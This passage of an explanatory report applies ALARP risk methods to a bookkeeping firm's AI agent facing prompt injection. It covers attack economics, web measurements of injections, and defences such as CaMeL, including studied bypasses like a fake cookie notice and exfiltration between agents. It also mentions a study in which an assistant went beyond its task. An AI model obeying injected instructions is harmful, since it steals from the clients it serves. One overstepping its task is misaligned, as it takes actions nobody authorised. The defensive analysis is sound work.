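Brown and Cox also found an advantage in facing an informed attacker. If the attacker can investigate both ports, they will not attack when they learn that neither attack would work, so the chance of an attack falls from certainty to 72%. The bookkeeping firm could therefore announce that it telephones suppliers before changing their bank details, because that check works even if criminals know about it. It should keep its £500 threshold for small losses secret.

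### Modelling the attacker's choice

*Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) offered a way to estimate a probability that changes with the defence. It combined statistical risk analysis with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide. According to *Insider threat modeling* (2019), which applies the method to disloyal employees, conventional risk analysis cannot represent an opponent's strategy. Game theory can represent it, but usually assumes that each side knows the other's beliefs and aims, which is unrealistic when one side is a thief.

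Adversarial risk analysis takes the defender's side only. For an attacker who can observe the defence, the calculation is

Expected loss under defence d = Σ P(a given d) × P(success given a and d) × loss

where the sum runs over every attack a that the attacker might choose. In an accident analysis, the first term would be the same for every defence.

To estimate the first term, the defender imagines the attacker's decision. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, use a sealed-bid auction to illustrate three kinds of uncertainty. For the bookkeeping firm, the first is chance, such as whether a particular email fools the agent. The second is ignorance of the thief's aims, resources and beliefs. The third is how the thief decides, which could be by careful calculation or by copying a friend. The firm can simulate thousands of thieves drawn at random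 from its guesses, work out the best attack for each thief, and count how often each attack is best.

The method is less pessimistic than game theory, which Banks and colleagues criticise for assuming that opponents always do the most damaging thing possible. But they say that the attacker's choice is the hardest quantity to estimate and that every version of the method takes significant effort. A thief may be thinking about the firm's defences while the firm thinks about the thief's plans, and each further layer of reasoning adds more quantities to guess. Experiments suggest that people rarely go beyond two layers, which limits how many the firm has to model. Even so, a firm with five staff is unlikely to do the full analysis, and a larger one could easily mistake the simulation's neat percentages for data.

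### What HSE does when likelihood is uncertain

HSE's 2001 document already allows for poor estimates of likelihood. It describes uncertainty from sparse data, doubts about the model, and systems so sensitive to their starting conditions that nobody can predict them. As the likelihood becomes less certain, HSE puts more weight on the consequences, especially if they would be serious or irreversible. It constructs credible scenarios of how the harm might happen, from a likely bad case to the worst possible one, and uses more severe scenarios when the uncertainty is greater.

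HSE also applies the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for failing to act. It does so when evidence or a plausible causal explanation gives good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, and the uncertainty is too great for an ordinary assessment. Prompt injection meets the first condition, since testers have repeatedly manipulated agents, and arguably the second, because nobody knows how many criminals will try. The firm therefore could not defend a weak control on the grounds that the likelihood of attack is unknown.

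Precaution is a reason for the firm to act, but it doesn't determine when the firm has done enough. It also works best when research will eventually settle the question, as it might for a suspected carcinogen. Attackers change their methods, so research on them goes out of date, and the firm cannot treat precaution as a temporary measure while it waits for better evidence. The firm can replace the missing likelihood in four practical ways, each suited to a different part of the decision.

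### Assuming that the attack happens

The simplest substitute is to treat the attack as certain and judge only how often it would succeed and how much harm it would do. This is already common advice in security. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit that publishes a list of the ten main risks in language model applications. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that OWASP advises designing the surrounding system on the assumption that an attacker will eventually get past the model's defences.

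The bookkeeping firm might assume that one determined thief makes 200 attempts. If each has an independent 0.2% chance of success, the thief has a 33% chance of succeeding at least once, and the expected loss is about £16,500. The firm can compare expected losses across designs without guessing how many such thieves exist. It can also assume that the thief succeeds and ask whether the client would survive the loss.

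This approach assumes that the firm has thought of the right attacks. It also treats far-fetched and everyday attacks as equally certain, so a firm that followed it strictly could spend as much on protecting against a bribed bank official as against false invoices. It leaves out how many attacks occur in a year, so it cannot show whether a control costing £8,000 a year is worth having. It is most useful for setting a maximum loss, since a loss that would ruin a client is unacceptable however many thieves are trying.

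### Defining the attacker in advance

Nuclear security uses a design basis threat, which defines the means and aims of an attacker that a system must withstand. ONR's *Security Assessment Principles for the Civil Nuclear Industry* (2022) require site operators to design, evaluate and test their protection against this threat. The government writes it with help from intelligence bodies such as the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, reviews it every year and revises it every three years. Operators must pay particular attention to insiders, because they have authorised access.

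For accidents, ONR compares estimated frequencies with its nine numerical safety targets. For security, it bases the level of protection on what thieves or saboteurs could do with the material, so a site holding more dangerous material needs stronger defences however rarely anyone attacks it. ONR publishes the safety targets but removes the annexes on categories of material and levels of protection from the public version of the security principles, which makes sense if attackers read what defenders publish.

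Some of the ALARP approach carries over to security. ONR expects operators to take "all reasonably practicable measures" to prepare for security events, and to record the improvements they considered and rejected. It also still considers likelihood. ONR's *Effective cyber and information risk management* (2024) tells inspectors to check that an operator has some way to measure likelihood, uses threat intelligence, and has a risk tolerance that its senior leaders have formally decided.

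The bookkeeping firm could define an attacker who knows which model the agent uses, has a copy to practise on, and has read the firm's payment rules. This attacker controls one genuine supplier's email account, can send 200 messages over three months, and has help from one ordinary employee, but cannot break into the bank. The firm would then require that this attacker never take more than £50,000 from any one client or £250,000 in total. Its testers would know which attacker to imitate, and the firm would have a definite standard to meet.

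The approach depends on who defines the attacker. The government does this for a nuclear operator, so the operator cannot choose a weak one. A bookkeeping firm that writes its own definition will be tempted to describe an attacker its agent can already defeat. It would be better for the firm's insurer or bank to write the definition, since either might have to pay if it underestimates the attacker.

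A fixed definition of the attacker also goes out of date. Three years between revisions is far too long for AI agents, because new methods of attack appear quickly. ONR partly addresses this by expecting operators to gather threat intelligence between revisions and to plan for attacks beyond the design basis. The firm would need to do both, because a system that withstands the defined attacker may fail completely against a slightly more capable one.

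### Calculating what an attack earns

A thief who wants money will usually keep attacking while it pays. The average profit from one attempt is

Profit = s × k × G − c

where s is the success rate, G the amount stolen, k the share the thief keeps, and c the cost of the attempt. If thieves keep everything, an attempt on the bookkeeping firm's agent brings in

0.002 × £50,000 = £100

on average, so any attempt that costs less than £100 is profitable. An email costs almost nothing to send. Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, reports that criminals advertise prompt injection tools by subscription. If a subscription cost £150 a month (an assumption), someone making 100 attempts a month would add £1.50 to the cost of each. With profits this large, more criminals will try and those already trying will send more, so the figure of 600 attempts would not last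 even if it were accurate today.

This exposes a weakness in the firm's plan to reduce the success rate to 1 in 1,500. That rate would meet the limit of 0.4 losses a year at 600 attempts, but each attempt would still bring the attacker £33 on average. If an attempt costs £2 (an assumption), the firm can make attacks unprofitable only by reducing the success rate to 1 in 25,000 or by keeping the prize below £1,000 at the present success rate. To demonstrate 1 in 25,000 by testing, the firm would need about 75,000 independent attempts without a success, whereas a bank can enforce a £1,000 limit straight away.

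Thieves rarely keep everything they steal, because they pay people to pass the money through other accounts and banks freeze some of it. At the original success rate, a thief who keeps a third would earn an average of £33 per attempt, still far more than £2.

With a few more assumptions, the profit calculation becomes a small adversarial risk analysis. For example, thieves might research a client and write a tailored invoice. The firm doesn't know what this costs them, so it gives equal weight to £20, £60 and £150 per attempt. If an attempt brings in £100 on average, thieves whose cost is £20 or £60 will attack, so the firm puts the chance that any one thief attacks at two in three. If a filter halves the success rate, an attempt brings in only £50 on average and the chance falls to one in three. Expected losses fall by three-quarters, because half as many thieves attack and half as many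 of their attempts work. Under the accident method, the firm would estimate a reduction of only half. But the true reduction could be much smaller if the thieves who gave up on invoices turned to false changes of bank details.

A payment limit is less of a deterrent when attackers can reuse a trick against many firms. Suppose a criminal group spends £20,000 developing a trick that works on 10% of agents, and each success yields only £1,000 because every firm has a payment limit. The group earns £100 per firm on average and recovers its development cost after 200 firms. Developing the trick for one firm would lose money, but once the trick exists, each additional firm is worth attacking. The bookkeeping firm's limit still reduces its own clients' losses, but the firm cannot count on it to keep the group away.

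The calculation leaves out people who attack for other reasons, such as a dismissed employee who wants revenge. It also assumes that thieves know roughly how often they will succeed. It shows that attacks will tend to increase, but not by how much or how fast.

### How many attacks there are

Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino (2026) provide the best public measurement of how common prompt injections are on the web, in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as orders to ignore previous instructions. After checking the matches, partly by hand, to remove tutorials and news articles, they found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million.

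Most of these injections were not attempts at theft. Website operators had placed 81% of them on their own sites. Across a larger collection that included two other sources, about 4,000 injections aimed to protect content from AI systems, 3,000 to identify AI visitors, and 1,500 to manipulate reputations. Only 220 of the injections in the archive came from ordinary users, through comments and forum posts. This group matters most to the bookkeeping firm, which also fears that an outsider will slip text into a channel the firm reads.

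Khodayari and colleagues also traced 95% of the injections in the larger collection to 54 templates, one of which appeared on 1,018 hosts. This is direct evidence that people reuse a method once it is available, though these methods were crude. When the researchers tried the injections on 13 models that were summarising web pages, the models complied at most 8% of the time, and at most 1.1% when the page kept its original structure.

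In April Google reported that its own search of successive versions of the same public archive found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. At that rate the number would triple in a year, but two dates do not establish a trend, and Google did not publish the counts. It found little sophistication, and most of the injections seemed to be experiments or pranks. Google's explanation fits the profit calculation. It says that attackers weigh costs against benefits, and that until recently a hijacked AI system often could not carry out their orders reliably. Google expects the attacks to grow in number and sophistication as agents become more capable and automation makes attacks cheaper.

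Records of actual incidents are harder to interpret. OWASP put prompt injection at the top of its list in August 2026, but Coker reports that it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that security teams fight prompt injection hard, so few successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if attacks were rare. According to Cyber Security News, OWASP had 7,714 incidents, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify, and gave the incident data about 25% of the weight in its ranking and a vote among practitioners 75%. The top ranking therefore mostly reflects expert concern.

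Proofpoint found criminals advertising tools for indirect prompt injection on underground forums, and it called the tools experimental. Proofpoint sells email security, so it benefits from concern about these attacks. The advertisements show that sellers expect customers, but not whether the tools work or how many people use them.

None of this evidence shows how many attacks a business inbox receives. Both large searches covered the public web and looked for known phrases, so they would have missed a polite email announcing a new bank account. The firm can get a better estimate by searching its own mail from the past year for hidden instructions and false invoices. That count would be a minimum, because the senders were writing to clerks and had no reason to attack an agent that did not yet exist.

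### Trying a range of attack rates

When the firm cannot justify a single attack probability, it can try several and see whether its decision changes. Brown and Cox recommend a formal version of this, in which the defender lists all the attack probabilities that fit the known facts, then picks the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss across the list.

The table below gives the expected number of £50,000 losses per year for three versions of the firm's agent. In the last version, the bank refuses to send more than £5,000 a year from any client to unfamiliar accounts. The limit is 0.4 losses a year.

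| Attempts a year | Original agent (0.2% succeed) | Agent with better filters (1 in 1,500 succeed) | Original agent with the bank's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 600 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 6,000 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| 60,000 | 120 | 40 | 0 |

The original agent meets the risk limit only if there are fewer than 200 attempts a year, and the agent with better filters meets it only up to 600. The bank's limit prevents a £50,000 loss at any attack rate, but thieves could still take many smaller sums.

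It can be easier to judge whether attacks will exceed 200 a year than to estimate their exact number. An analysis in Schneier's *Terrorist Attacks and Comparable Risks, Part 1* takes this approach to terrorism. It finds that deaths from terrorism in the United States and Canada would have to increase 35-fold before the yearly risk of death approached 1 in 100,000, which it treats as the level regulators usually call unacceptable. A margin that wide is less reassuring for terrorism than it would be for accidents, because one attack can multiply a year's deaths.

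This method's weak point is the choice of range. If the firm includes absurdly high attack rates, only hard limits or refusal will pass, and if it stops at a convenient number, the exercise proves nothing. Practical facts can help set the upper end. If the agent reads 50,000 emails a year (another assumption), 5,000 attacks would make one message in ten fraudulent, and the staff would probably notice. The firm should also vary the success rate, since a patient thief may send only three convincing messages.

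### Which parts of the ALARP test survive

A firm must still justify leaving out a measure, because the burden of explaining falls on the firm whether or not the attacker adapts. Relevant good practice also still applies, because a rule such as telephoning the supplier does not depend on an estimate of how often fraud occurs. However, HSE's assumption that established practice is still up to date is riskier here, because a practice can stop working on the day someone publishes a way round it.

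An upper limit also remains usable when the attacker adapts, if the firm states it as the size of a loss. "No client can lose more than £50,000" means the same thing whether attackers make 60 attempts or 60,000. The firm's other limit, a 1 in 1,000 chance per client per year, still describes the risk clients should have to bear, but past losses cannot show that the firm has met it. The firm can replace that evidence with a design basis threat. It would then have to show that the defined attacker cannot cause the loss, and someone other than the firm should approve the definition.

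The comparison of cost with benefit needs the most change. The firm has to estimate the number of attacks with and without each measure, considering whether thieves would give up or switch to another route. It should then repeat the comparison across a range of attack rates. If a measure is worth adopting throughout the range, the firm can adopt it without settling on a single rate. It can leave out a measure whose cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit throughout the range.

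Between those cases, the decision depends on a guess about how often criminals will attack. The firm may still have to make that guess, but it should record the attack rate at which its decision would change and reconsider when the rate it observes gets close. An annual review would be too slow, since a new trick can multiply the number of attempts within a week.

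## Choosing measures to reduce the risk

Nobody knows how often criminals will attack the bookkeeping firm's agent, so the firm should prefer measures that work at any attack rate. The order in which safety engineers rank measures favours this kind. ONR expects duty-holders to eliminate a hazard if they can, otherwise to reduce it, and only then to control it. Among controls, it prefers engineered protection to procedures that people have to follow. For example, a plant that uses flammable hydraulic fluid should look for a fluid that doesn't burn before it relies on staff to keep flames away.

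The hazard is what the agent could do if it obeyed an attacker. The firm can remove part of this hazard by withholding a tool or data source, and reduce the rest by limiting permissions and amounts. It can then add rules that ordinary software enforces outside the model. Model training, detectors and human approval come last, because each works only if the model, detector or person recognises the attack.

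### Withholding tools and data

The agent has to see suppliers' bills to pay them, but it doesn't need clients' payroll files. If the firm removes the agent's access to those files, no email can make the agent leak them. A second agent that never reads outside email could handle payroll.

A deployer can also supply a tool only when the task requires it. Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026) point out in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* that an agent asked to summarise an email does not need to send, forward or delete anything. Their software hides each risky tool until the task requires it and a trusted source has authorised its use. In their tests, injected instructions never triggered a hidden tool, except when the researchers let the injected text forge the authorisation, which made the protection collapse.

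At the bookkeeping firm, the tool for changing a supplier's bank details might appear only after an employee has telephoned the supplier and personally recorded the call. If the agent could record the call because an email mentioned one, an attacker could unlock the tool by sending such an email. Hiding a tool also does not stop the agent from misusing it after authorisation, for instance by entering the wrong account number.

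### Three powers that an agent should not combine

Some permissions are dangerous mainly in combination. A common rule of thumb, which Meta calls the "Rule of Two", is that an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three powers: reading untrusted input, reaching sensitive data or systems, and changing things or communicating with outsiders. For example, an agent that reads payroll files and email from strangers cannot leak the files if it has no way to send them. If an agent can read and send payroll files but never sees outside text, strangers have no way to instruct it. The firm's agent, as first designed, has all three powers.

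*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter principle, that once an agent has read untrusted input, its design should make it impossible for that input to trigger any action with harmful side effects. David C similarly recommends that a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. A stranger who emails the firm has no right to pay bills from clients' accounts, so an agent reading that email should not have that right either.

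Taken literally, this forbids one agent from both reading and paying bills, but the firm can divide the work. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and can answer only whether it is an invoice, and a later step sends on the files marked "yes". A malicious file can then do no more than get itself marked as an invoice and sent to accounts, and its author could have got a file there anyway by sending a real invoice.

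### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, applies this kind of separation to more varied tasks. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works and extends it. Suppose an employee of the bookkeeping firm types "Pay today's bill from Harlow Paper" (a fictional supplier).

1. A planning model reads the request and a description of the available tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the amount, looks up Harlow's account number in the supplier file and makes the payment.
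2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When it fetches the email, it labels the text with its source and with who may read it.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the amount. The interpreter stores this answer without showing it to the planning model.
4. The label follows the data, so anything the program works out from the email also counts as untrusted.
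5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter compares the labels with the deployer's rules and allows or refuses the action.

If the email contains a hidden order to send out the payroll file, it may fool the second model, but that model can only return a wrong amount. The program has no step that opens the payroll file, and nothing in the email can add one. Security engineers call this property control-flow integrity. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a mathematical model of such designs and proves that changes to data labelled untrusted cannot influence any value that tests as trusted, though the usefulness of this proof depends on how accurate the labels are.

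CaMeL checks its rules while the program is running. Nikolaou and colleagues added a check of the whole program before it starts. One of their rules is

AG (send money → not (recipient tainted or amount tainted))

where AG means "at every point on every path through the program", and a tainted value is one that untrusted data has influenced. Other rules set an order of events, so the firm could forbid any change of bank details until someone has confirmed it. If a program could break a rule, the checker finds the path on which this would happen, and the planning model tries again before any money has moved.

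### What the separation leaves open

That payment rule would stop the firm's agent from paying any bill, because the amount always comes from the supplier. The firm could instead require the account number to come from its own supplier file and accept amounts up to a cap from the email. An inflated bill below the cap would then go through. CaMeL prevents an outsider from choosing the agent's steps, but the outsider still supplies some of the data those steps use.

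An attacker can also influence which of the planned steps the agent takes. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a screen, whose plans need branches for events such as a cookie notice. They placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's website while still following its plan.

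The separation can also fail when one agent passes work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked three CaMeL agents working together to send a colleague a summary of the applicants. The coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as trusted, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers' remedy is to pass such data between agents through a separate channel that the receiving agent's planning model cannot read.

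In their larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with it, and never with the extra channel. The improvement came almost entirely from two older models, because attacks on GPT-5.5 failed even without protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this may reflect the limited attacks in the test.

CaMeL also treats the employee's input as trusted. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that if a user pastes in text from a stranger, the labels are wrong from the start.

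### What it costs in completed tasks

According to Narisetty and colleagues, the agent in CaMeL's original evaluation completed 77% of tasks with the protection and 84% without it, and the protection almost tripled the number of tokens it used. But those tasks suited CaMeL's design, because only 6 of the 97 required the agent to change its plan along the way, as Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn*. They wrote 60 tasks that all require such a change, for example because the customer has to log in before checking out. GPT-4o completed 53% of these tasks without protection. With CaMeL, neither GPT-4o nor the three other models in the main comparison completed any.

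CaMeL lowers task completion less for stronger models, at least when a good planner can foresee what might happen. On a test that divides professional tasks among several agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models. The loss is larger for agents that operate a screen. With one plan, Foerster and colleagues' version of CaMeL completed 28% of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do unprotected. It completed 57% when it could try five plans.

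Letting the agent replan recovers some of the lost tasks but gives attackers another way to manipulate it. *Kaer* (2026) describes a system that replans under security rules when a step fails, which solved 8 of 14 difficult tasks. In a variant that passed free text back to the planner, the most successful attacks sent instructions through the replanning route.

The bookkeeping firm would probably lose little on routine work such as paying a named bill, which Li and colleagues give as an example of a task that an agent can plan completely in advance. The firm could send unusual correspondence to a clerk.

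CaMeL may be less secure than its near-zero attack success rates suggest. Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have mostly tested such designs against fixed sets of attacks, and earlier defences also looked strong in such tests until attackers adapted. The team ran a small adaptive test on Progent, a related system that checks every tool call against a list of permissions. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with the defence in mind succeeded no more often, at 2.6%. The test used one weak model and one style of attack, so it offers only slight reassurance.

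### Why human approval weakens with volume

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests its coding agent shows them. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that users miss dangerous ones. The software blog Hyrax reports a more direct test by Anthropic, in which human testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated reviewer stopped 89%. Anthropic sells the reviewer, but the decline among the testers is consistent with *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), in which software practitioners told researchers that they clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped the review when short of time.

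Some users stop reviewing agents' actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched to approving everything automatically. In 31, the approval request did not make clear what the action would do.

Asking people to approve fewer actions does not necessarily make them review each one more carefully. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Participants who reviewed every action individually spent about eight seconds on each and approved 40% of those that went beyond the task. Another group set rules in advance and received an average of 11 requests instead of 18, but when asked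 about an action beyond the task, they approved it 67% of the time. The assistant overstepped without being manipulated by an attacker. Some participants may also have wanted extras such as $12 travel insurance, so the 40% is not a pure error rate.

Suppose the bookkeeping firm's agent prepares 20,000 payments a year and a person approves each one. With 600 attempts and a 0.2% success rate, 1.2 of those payments would be fraudulent, or about one in 17,000. The approver would have to catch two-thirds of the frauds to meet the limit of 0.4 losses a year. Someone who caught 60%, like Yan's first group, would leave 0.48 losses, and someone who caught 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, would leave 1.04. Neither group was checking invoices, but both were looking for something far more common than one case in 17,000.

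Even an attentive approver may see nothing suspicious. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. If an attacker got a supplier's account number changed in March, the approver in April sees a genuine bill from a known supplier for the right amount. Attackers may also target the approver directly. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google DeepMind expects attacks that deliberately tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries.

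Approval is more useful when the firm reserves it for a few decisions and shows the approver the relevant details. The firm could require it only for new payees and changed bank details, perhaps five cases a week, and display the old account number, the new one and the source of the change. Hyrax reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. The difference suggests that people read what they regard as a real decision, although they may just disagree with plans more often.

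### Measures that hold when the model is fooled

A detector's value depends on how often it catches attacks, which the firm can only estimate, but a payment limit at the bank works the same whether or not the agent's model has been manipulated. The table applies this distinction to the firm's main options.

| Measure | Effect if an attacker fools the model | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
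| No access to payroll files | The agent cannot leak them | Someone restores the access for convenience |
| Bank's limit on payments to unfamiliar accounts | The loss stays below the limit | Thieves take many small sums |
| CaMeL or a similar design | An email cannot add a step | The email contains false data, or a label is wrong |
| Software that blocks a change of bank details until an employee calls the supplier | The change waits for the call | The employee uses the number in the fraudulent email |
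| Detector | It may catch the message | The attacker rewords the message |
| Human approval of every payment | The approver may notice | The approver is tired, or sees nothing wrong |
| Training the model to resist | None | The attacker finds wording that works |

The first four measures are preferable when criminals may attack the agent, partly because criminals cannot weaken them by practising. No wording will persuade the bank to raise its limit, for example. The firm can also check a £5,000 limit with two test payments, one just below it and one just above, whereas thousands of test attacks may not be enough to show that attacks rarely succeed.

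Measures that depend on recognising an attack also tend to fail together. Suppose the agent obeys 0.2% of malicious messages and a detector misses 20% of malicious messages overall. If the two fail independently, 0.04% of attempts succeed, which gives 0.24 losses a year and meets the firm's limit. But the detector is often a language model itself, so a message that fools one may fool the other, and an attacker who adapts will look for such messages. If every message that fools the agent also gets past the detector, the firm still has 1.2 losses a year, the same as without the detector.

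Detectors and resistant models are still worth having because they reduce the small losses that a payment limit allows and can warn the firm that someone is trying to manipulate the agent. They can also block legitimate work. In Li and colleagues' tests, one detector could not distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones and cut GPT-4o's completion rate from 53% to zero. Another did not reduce the completion rate when there was no attack, but it let 27% of attacks through.

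### What counts as good practice at the end of 2026

No regulator has approved a code of practice for bookkeeping agents, so the firm has to look for relevant good practice in more general guidance.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority issued a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. A month earlier, staff of the government's technology agency had proposed a more detailed scheme in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025). The scheme matches controls to what an agent can do, such as make payments or run code, and ranks the controls in three levels. Any organisation using the scheme must adopt the first level. Khoo and colleagues expect significant residual risk even with several controls in place.

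| Guidance | Date | Status | What it offers the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC, David C's post | December 2025 | Advice from a national security body | Limit the agent's actions with safeguards outside the model, and log failed tool calls |
| NCSC and partner agencies | May 2026 | Joint government guidance | Use agents for low-risk tasks, with human approval for high-impact actions |
| ETSI TS 104 223 | 2025 | Voluntary specification from a European standards body | Baseline security requirements for AI systems in general |
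| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 2023 | Voluntary framework from the US standards institute | Broad principles, without specific technical measures for agents |
| Khoo and colleagues, Singapore | December 2025 | Research by government staff | Controls matched to each capability |
| OWASP's list of ten risks | August 2026 | Advice from a non-profit | Design the system on the assumption that attackers will get past the model |

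Nearly all of this belongs on the third of four levels in ONR's ranking of sources, just above unwritten custom. The NCSC's advice is the most specific and comes from a government body, but not one that regulates bookkeepers. David C organised that advice around the ETSI specification, so the two are not fully independent and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. ONR discourages duty-holders from combining standards when one covers the whole case, but none does here, so the firm has to combine them.

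On this evidence, the firm can treat four measures as relevant good practice. It should give the agent no more access than the task needs, enforce limits on its actions in ordinary software, require human approval for a small number of high-impact actions, and keep logs that would reveal failed attacks. It should also add a fifth measure from ordinary payment practice, which is to call suppliers on a number already on file before changing their bank details. The NCSC recommends the research behind CaMeL, but CaMeL does not yet qualify as good practice because its performance varies too much between tasks and few people have tested it against attackers who adapt. The firm should not treat a detector or a resistant model as sufficient by itself, because the NCSC and OWASP both advise deployers to expect such defences to fail.

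### When common practice is inadequate

Good practice in a young industry may be little more than shared habit. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compares five commercial agents with the research literature and finds that the agents largely fail to enforce permissions by fixed rules. Instead, they rely on users to approve actions or on a language model to review them, and users may have little control over that model. Practice is also changing quickly, so the measures a firm adopts by copying the industry depend on when it copies them. In August 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default for most subscribers to its coding agent.

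The objection holds for unwritten custom, which ONR ranks lowest. HSE also presumes that an established practice already balances risk against sacrifice. That presumption is weak for AI agents, because software companies chose these defaults largely for their own products, without the wider discussion that HSE relies on.

The firm can therefore test each common practice by assuming that the model follows the attacker's instructions and working out how much the client would lose. Requiring approval for every payment fails this test on the figures above, no matter how many companies rely on it. A payment limit set at the bank passes if the client could survive the largest loss the limit allows.

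Accepting this objection does not mean the firm must adopt every stronger design that researchers publish, since good practice need not be the best practice. But because the risk is new, the firm has to look for further measures, and CaMeL is an obvious candidate for routine bills. The firm cannot reject it on the grounds that competitors do not use it. To justify rejecting it, the firm would have to show that the cost of building the system, and of the tasks it could no longer complete, is grossly disproportionate to the losses that the bank's limit still allows.

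## Testing whether a further measure is grossly disproportionate

To justify leaving out a measure such as CaMeL, the bookkeeping firm can compare what it would cost each year with the harm it would prevent. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views from the files of the UK Onshore Pipeline Operators' Association, expresses the test as a ratio. A duty-holder may refuse a measure if

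cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

A measure is grossly disproportionate if the ratio of its cost to the value of the harm it prevents exceeds the disproportion factor. With a factor of 10, the firm would have to spend up to £10 to prevent £1 of harm.

The checklist's example is a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 240. At £1.25 million per death and smaller sums for injuries, the expected harm over the plant's 25-year life comes to £8,200. With a factor of 10, the company might reasonably have to spend about £82,000 to remove the risk. If the true chance were 1 in 10,000, that amount would rise to £820,000, so an error in the frequency changes the result as much as a proportionate error in the factor.

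The firm can carry out the test in six steps.

1. List the options, starting with the safest, and include partial measures and combinations.
2. Adopt relevant good practice, and whatever else it takes to get below the upper limit, without asking whether the ratio is favourable.
3. For each remaining measure, estimate the yearly cost and the yearly loss it would prevent.
4. Divide the cost by the loss prevented, and compare the result with the disproportion factor.
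5. Change the uncertain assumptions and see whether the decision changes.
6. Record the reason for each refusal.

The second step exists because HSE and ONR do not accept a calculation as justification for an intolerable risk or a departure from good practice.

### Choosing the factor

According to HSE, the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what makes a cost grossly disproportionate. The best-known figures come from the Sizewell B inquiry, where John Locke, a former Director General of HSE, suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, he suggested about 2 if the risk was low and about 10 if it was high. ONR still cites these figures, but only as suggestions, and HSE called them rules of thumb.

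Later guidance mostly stays within this range but doesn't agree on a single number. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a now-withdrawn circular for inspectors of major hazards, used a factor of at least 1, and possibly 2, for risks close to broadly acceptable, and at least 10 at the upper limit. The 61508 Association's *ALARP Framework* (2019), written for the process industries, recommends 5. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026) recommends 10 for pipelines, unless a company already has its own figure. It also reports that Ireland's utilities regulator requires at least 2, and a robust justification for anything below 10.

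The firm imposes the risk on its clients, so they are closer to members of the public than to workers, and the firm should start from a factor of 10. If a measure's ratio is well above 10, the firm can refuse it without arguing about which published factor is right.

### Why the factors fit money only by analogy

Locke was discussing a nuclear power station, and later guidance weighs cost mainly against deaths and injuries. Stolen money is different because a refund can repair most of the harm. Suppose a measure costs £48,000 a year and saves the firm's 400 clients a total of £4,800. At a factor of 10, the firm would have to adopt it, but the clients would probably prefer to share the £48,000, at £120 each.

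This objection is strong for clients who can easily absorb a loss, but weaker for a café that loses £50,000 and then cannot pay its staff, because the total harm exceeds the sum stolen. A high factor allows for such consequences and for errors in the firm's estimates, but nobody has measured how large that allowance needs to be. A leaked payroll file is more like an injury, and the firm would have to invent a monetary value for the harm before it could calculate anything.

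The factors suit harm to other people better than the firm's own losses. HM Treasury's *Managing risks to the public* (2005) points out that businesses may create risks for others and leave those risks out of their decisions. A factor above 1 helps to correct for this. The firm's own losses don't need this correction, because the firm already has a reason to spend up to £1 to save £1.

HSE's checklist and the 61508 Association both apply the factor only to harm to people. The checklist subtracts the company's own savings from the cost, while the 61508 Association adds them to the benefit at face value. Adapted from the checklist, the firm's test is

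(cost − the firm's own savings) ÷ harm to others > disproportion factor

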